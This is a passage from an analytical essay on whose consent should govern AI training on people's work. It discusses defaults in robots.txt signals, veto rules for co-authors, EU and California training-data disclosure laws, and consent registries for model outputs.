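Governments face a similar problem. Simmons finds that in most modern states consent binds only a small minority of citizens, and that voting doesn't normally count as consent. Some theories base legitimate authority on something else, such as the view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an authority is justified insofar as it helps people fulfil duties they already have. Training could also be legitimate without the contributor's consent, if one of these theories justifies it better than fictitious consent does.

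#### Fair terms and payment

India's proposed licence treats authors roughly as a state treats a landowner when it buys her land for a railway against her will. The state pays her but doesn't claim that she agreed. The purchase may be justified if the price is fair and the railway is useful.

A related idea is fair play. Simmons mentions the view that someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, even if he never agreed to them, because he has taken advantage of the arrangement. More than a billion people now use AI systems that learned from other people's writing, and one could argue that these users should let the systems learn from theirs. This argument has some force for a free model that its users maintain together, much less for a commercial service whose customers already pay a monthly fee, and none for people who don't use AI.

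Payment also doesn't resolve every objection. It could compensate the journalist for lost work, but the sister in the forum post doesn't want a share of the revenue from her brother's story.

#### Democratic authorisation

A legislature can decide for everyone, including people who disagree, and voters can later replace it. This gives it a better claim to permit training on people's work than a company that nobody elected. An EU developer that trains on works whose rightsholders have not reserved their rights can say that the European Parliament and the member states allowed it.

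But a law, like an old contract, may have been written without AI training in mind. The EU's text and data mining exception is older than ChatGPT, though the AI Act's later reference to it suggests that lawmakers had by then accepted its use for training. Many contributors also live outside the EU. A Brazilian photographer whose pictures a German company copies has no vote in Germany or the EU, so the usual argument that she had a say in the law doesn't apply to her.

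#### Decisions about relations between people

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that relying on individual consent or payment rests on a misunderstanding of what companies do with data. A company collects data about one person largely to learn about others who resemble him. In Viljoen's example, a company called TattooView AI collects images of Adam's tattoo, and the authorities use what it learns to detain Ben as a suspected gang member. Paying Adam doesn't help Ben, and neither does giving Adam a right to keep his own data from being used against him.

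A second example compares two organisations that record how much water each household uses. Watercorp wants to sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers, while Waterorg, a public authority in a drought-prone region, wants to share out water fairly. A rule based only on whether each household agreed would treat the two alike. A resident who fears that Waterorg will use the data against her gains little by refusing, because Waterorg can estimate her habits from similar households. If many people refuse, its plans get worse for everyone, and the poorest and driest districts suffer most. Viljoen concludes that people should decide through democratic institutions which data an organisation may collect and for what purpose.

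The theory is about data on people, but it also describes a translator's position well. If enough of her colleagues license their work, a developer can build a system that takes her clients whether or not she took part. Refusing keeps her own translations out of the system but doesn't protect her income. She needs some say over what translators as a group supply and on what terms.

Collective decisions raise the problem of who belongs to the collective. A water authority serves a definite town, while a model trained on the web learns from people around the world and affects others who have never posted anything. Viljoen acknowledges that democratic governance has to identify the relevant public and give special concern to some minority interests. Both tasks are at least as hard as finding out whether someone consented.

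Collective decisions suit some objections better than others. Translators who fear for their livelihoods share a problem and may reasonably accept a collective decision about it. But a woman whose brother described her drinking in a forum post wants that one story left out, and a vote by the forum's users would not give them a stronger claim over it than she has.

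## Rules for deciding whose objection counts

A dataset builder who receives an objection from the sister but permission from her brother and the forum needs a rule for deciding which to follow. Lawmakers and AI developers have to make such choices for millions of works at a time, usually without knowing who gave each permission or refusal.

### Recording who set the signal

A refusal in robots.txt looks the same whether a shopkeeper or her software supplier wrote it. An extra line could tell them apart, for instance:

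```
Set-by: platform default
```

The platform would change this to "owner" once she confirmed or changed the setting. Dataset builders could keep the same kind of record for permissions, such as "licensed by publisher, author not asked". No current signal records who set it, so Lawenda had to infer this for each refusal.

He describes three designs for platforms. The second column applies the rates he measured to 10,000 sites.

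| Design | Sites that refuse | What a refusal shows about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by default, with a notice | About 6,000 to 9,500 | She hasn't changed the setting |
| Question at sign-up | Not measured | She chose to refuse, if the question was fair |
| No default | At most about 210 | She found the setting and chose to refuse |

Asking customers at sign-up seems best for new customers because it gets an answer from people who would never open the settings page. But it misses existing customers, and a platform can easily distort the answers. Lawenda cites research on cookie notices, which found that preselected options changed how people responded and that some notices registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. A platform could treat existing customers as having refused by default and ask them the next time they log in.

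Labelling defaults could also give developers an excuse to ignore them. In 2012 Microsoft switched on Do Not Track, a browser signal asking websites not to follow people around the web, for users who accepted Internet Explorer's standard settings. An American advertising body responded that its members didn't have to honour a signal set by a browser maker. Since the signal didn't show who had set it, people who had deliberately switched it on could be ignored too. A label would have protected those people, but it would also have made it easier to ignore users who had kept the default.

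The law would therefore have to define the legal effect of a labelled default. It could require developers to honour a default refusal until the owner answers, since she can still reverse it.

### When co-authors disagree

Suppose five people write a paper together, and each has a 10% probability of refusing AI training, independently of the others. If each has a veto, the share of such papers that stays out is

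1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Under majority rule, a paper stays out only if at least three of the five refuse:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If one lead author decides for everyone, the figure is 10%. The rules also differ in how often they go against an individual author:

| Rule | Papers left out | Refusing authors whose paper goes in anyway | Willing authors whose paper stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
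| Veto for each author | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| Lead author decides | 10% | 72% | 8% |
| Majority | 0.9% | 95% | 0.4% |

Majority rule overrides nearly everyone who refuses, because an objector on a five-author paper needs at least two of her four colleagues to agree with her. A veto lets one author override willing coauthors, which happens more often as teams grow. With ten authors, it keeps out 65% of papers.

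Authors who never reply can keep out more papers than authors who refuse. If 10% of authors refuse, another 30% never reply, and a paper needs five explicit agreements, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of papers are included. A developer that wants more papers might gain more from following up on missing replies than from abolishing the veto.

The calculation changes if refusals are correlated, which is likely because people often write with colleagues who share their views. If a paper's five authors always agree, every rule leaves out 10% of papers. In a less extreme case, a library covers five fields of equal size. Half the authors in one field refuse, independently of their co-authors, and nobody in the other four does. The overall refusal rate is still 10%, but a veto now leaves out 19% of papers and majority rule 10%. The veto leaves out fewer papers than before, but they all come from one field,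 which loses 97% of its papers. A model trained on the rest might learn very little about that field.

Under the draft internet standard for AI preferences, the most restrictive signal normally applies, which is close to a veto. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* acknowledges that somebody will have to resolve conflicts between rightholders but does not specify how.

Whose objection counts should probably depend on the work. In a collection of essays, each contributor can control her own chapter without affecting the others. Co-authors of a single text could choose who decides when they submit it, as they already choose a corresponding author, and that person would have at least some authority from the rest. A patient described in a medical paper shouldn't be bound by the authors' choice, because her objection is about her privacy and she never joined the team.

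### What institutions owe the people they decide for

An author who can't overrule her publisher may still be entitled to information and payment. Under Article 19 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone to whom an author has licensed or transferred rights must tell her at least once a year how they have used her work and what revenue it has earned. Article 18 entitles authors to appropriate and proportionate pay. A novelist in an EU country should learn that her publisher has licensed her book for training, but perhaps only months after the developer has used it. Neither article applies to programmers, and EU countries may exempt publishers from reporting to people whose contribution to a work was not significant.

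An author can influence a licensing deal only if she hears about the offer before the publisher accepts it. A law could require publishers to tell authors the developer's name, the price and the length of the licence for each offer, and give them 30 days to refuse. Developers often want to keep these terms secret, so a publisher that insisted on disclosing them could lose the deal to a competitor that didn't. If the duty applied to every publisher, developers couldn't avoid it by switching publishers.

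She would also need to be able to withdraw in time. A right to leave next year is of little use if the developer trains this month, so a withdrawal should at least apply to every later licence and training run.

A duty to act in contributors' interests is more demanding. EU law already requires collecting societies to act in the best interests of the rightholders they represent. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, imposes a similar duty on some data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes and must run the service through a separate legal entity. If it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest and tell them the intended uses of the data before they consent.

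A cooperative that offers its diabetic members' glucose readings to developers could fall under these rules. A publisher or picture agency generally would not, because the act excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content. A platform that sells access to its users' posts is probably excluded too, because it licenses data it already holds. The act therefore does little about the institutions that most often decide for contributors.

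By 2025, the EU's public register listed at most a few dozen intermediaries, and the number of registrations doesn't show how many people use them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to make registration voluntary and relax the requirement for a separate legal entity. This might attract more intermediaries, but it would also let those that dislike the duties stay out.

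The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that online companies holding people's data should owe them duties of loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do to their patients and clients. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from the very uses that harm its users. That objection is convincing for a platform whose shareholders want it to sell more data, but much weaker for a cooperative owned by its contributors. The copyright directive gives authors rights, but according to its preamble they are often reluctant to take their contractual partners to court, so a regulator or union may have to enforce those rights for them.

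### What a contributor can find out

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. For websites a developer crawled itself, the summary must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer must also name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for one type of content, such as text or images.

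For data licensed from rightholders or their representatives, the developer only has to say whether it has such licences and what type of content they cover. The European Commission justifies this by noting that the rightholders are parties to the agreements. But an author whose publisher signed the licence isn't a party to it, and may be the person who needs to know about it.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets, covering twelve topics, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the data's sources, the collection dates, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI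 Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and contains no compliance mechanism.

Here is roughly what four contributors could learn if a developer followed both laws carefully:

| Contributor | EU summary | California disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger with her own small site | Probably nothing, because her domain isn't among the largest | That the developer collected web pages |
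| A user of a large forum | The forum's domain, but not which posts | Perhaps that the forum was a source |
| An author whose publisher licensed her book | That the developer licensed some text | That the developer licensed some data |
| A patient whose records are in a private dataset | A general description, or the dataset's name if it is publicly known | That the data include personal information |

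None of them could find her own work. Even if the blogger's domain is missing from the list, the developer may have used her work. If a developer crawled 20 million domains, the list would leave out 18 million of them. It also wouldn't include pages the developer got from Common Crawl's archive, which counts as a public dataset. She could search Common Crawl's index for her address, but she would need to know which version of the archive the developer used.

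#### What developers have published

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grade the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) scored five early documents against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been intended as an official summary, scored 33% and 25%.

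By 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries, most with grades of C or D. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl didn't say which version. The number of summaries has since risen to 80, and another 46 models apparently lack one, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

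A company can get a good grade even if contributors can't find their work in its summary. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the image company Bria an A for usefulness, noting that it trained only on licensed data and so had relatively little to disclose. A photographer whose agency had licensed her pictures to Bria could not expect to find them in the summary.

The EU has begun to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has launched a complaint tool. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever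 is higher. Enforcement may lead to fuller summaries, but the AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published documents under AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds none of the documents specific enough to guarantee the protection of copyright or personal data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued instead, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed, and CAIDP, a group that supports the law, expected a ruling later that year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

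#### A lookup for individuals

Developers have a legitimate reason not to publish a complete list of their sources, since it would show competitors how they build their models. But they could tell the blogger whether they used her site without revealing much else. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular unlisted domain. This is voluntary, and because it applies to domains, it doesn't help someone whose posts are on a large forum.

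BigCode's search tool for programmers shows that username lookup can work for an open dataset. A developer with a secret dataset could limit the number of searches and require proof that the person searching controls the account or website. Searching by name would be riskier because a stranger could find out what a dataset contains about someone else.

The EU summary also comes too late, because it is due only when a developer puts its model on the market. A lookup would have to open earlier, while the developer was still assembling its data.

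### Control over the finished model

Contributors might also want a say in what a model does after training. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, by researchers at Sony AI, proposes asking for consent when a developer trains a model, when someone requests an output from it, and when that person wants to publish the result.

In its main example, a user asks a music generator for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. One program identifies the song and the singer, and a second looks both up in a consent registry. Grimes lets people combine her voice with their own original songs, but not with somebody else's. The song has no entry, which counts as a refusal. The system therefore rejects the request and suggests changing it. Rightholders could also set conditions on where users may publish the results.

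The main advantage of this scheme is that a singer could change her mind even after training, because the registry would apply her new answer to the next request. She could also accept some uses and refuse others.

However, the scheme works best for famous people. Someone who asks for "a sad piano ballad" names no composer, so the system has nobody to look up, even though thousands of composers influenced the model. The paper acknowledges this limit and predicts that well-known artists will benefit more than obscure ones. A forum user would gain almost nothing, because hardly anyone will ask a chatbot to write like her. As with output filters, users could also avoid the registry by running a model whose weights are public.

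A contributor's claim seems strongest when an output copies her work, imitates her voice or reveals something about her. It is much weaker when a stranger uses the model for something unrelated, such as fixing a spreadsheet. Giving every contributor a veto over release would be unworkable. If 100 million people had contributed to a model and one in a million objected, 100 people could each block it. The dangers of a powerful model also affect people who contributed nothing, which is a good reason to leave decisions about its release or withdrawal to a public authority.

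A group that supplies much of a specialised system's data can reasonably ask for more. Te Hiku Media, for example, could license its Māori recordings only for a system that its speakers can use for free, and require the system to be withdrawn if the developer breaks that condition. Such a contract would give contributors control, but only those whose data the developer can't easily replace could get these terms.

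#### The case against vetoes

Even a veto limited to training takes work to administer. If contacting an author and recording the answer takes 20 minutes, a publisher with 10,000 authors needs about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work. A large publisher could manage that. At the same rate, a developer with a billion web pages would need about 200,000 working years. The developer could automate most of this, but only for people it can identify and reach.

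A veto also creates hold-outs, people who delay their agreement to get a better price. One of five co-authors could demand most of the fee for a book, since the other four can't license it without her. Someone who has written a few thousand forum comments can't do this, because the developer can leave those comments out. Hold-outs are therefore a much better argument against vetoes over jointly owned works than against letting people remove their own contributions.

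The concern about smaller languages is more serious. Lawenda didn't measure whether platforms' default refusals make models worse in Czech, Slovak or Hungarian. The effect is probably small for now because so few sites refuse. But a few publishers may hold much of the good writing in a small language. If they all refuse, a developer can't easily replace it, and speakers who never had a say would get a worse model.

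More precise permissions would address part of this concern. A Czech novelist might refuse to let a general chatbot learn from her books but gladly contribute them to a Czech speech system for blind readers. If her only signal is "ai-train=no", she refuses both.
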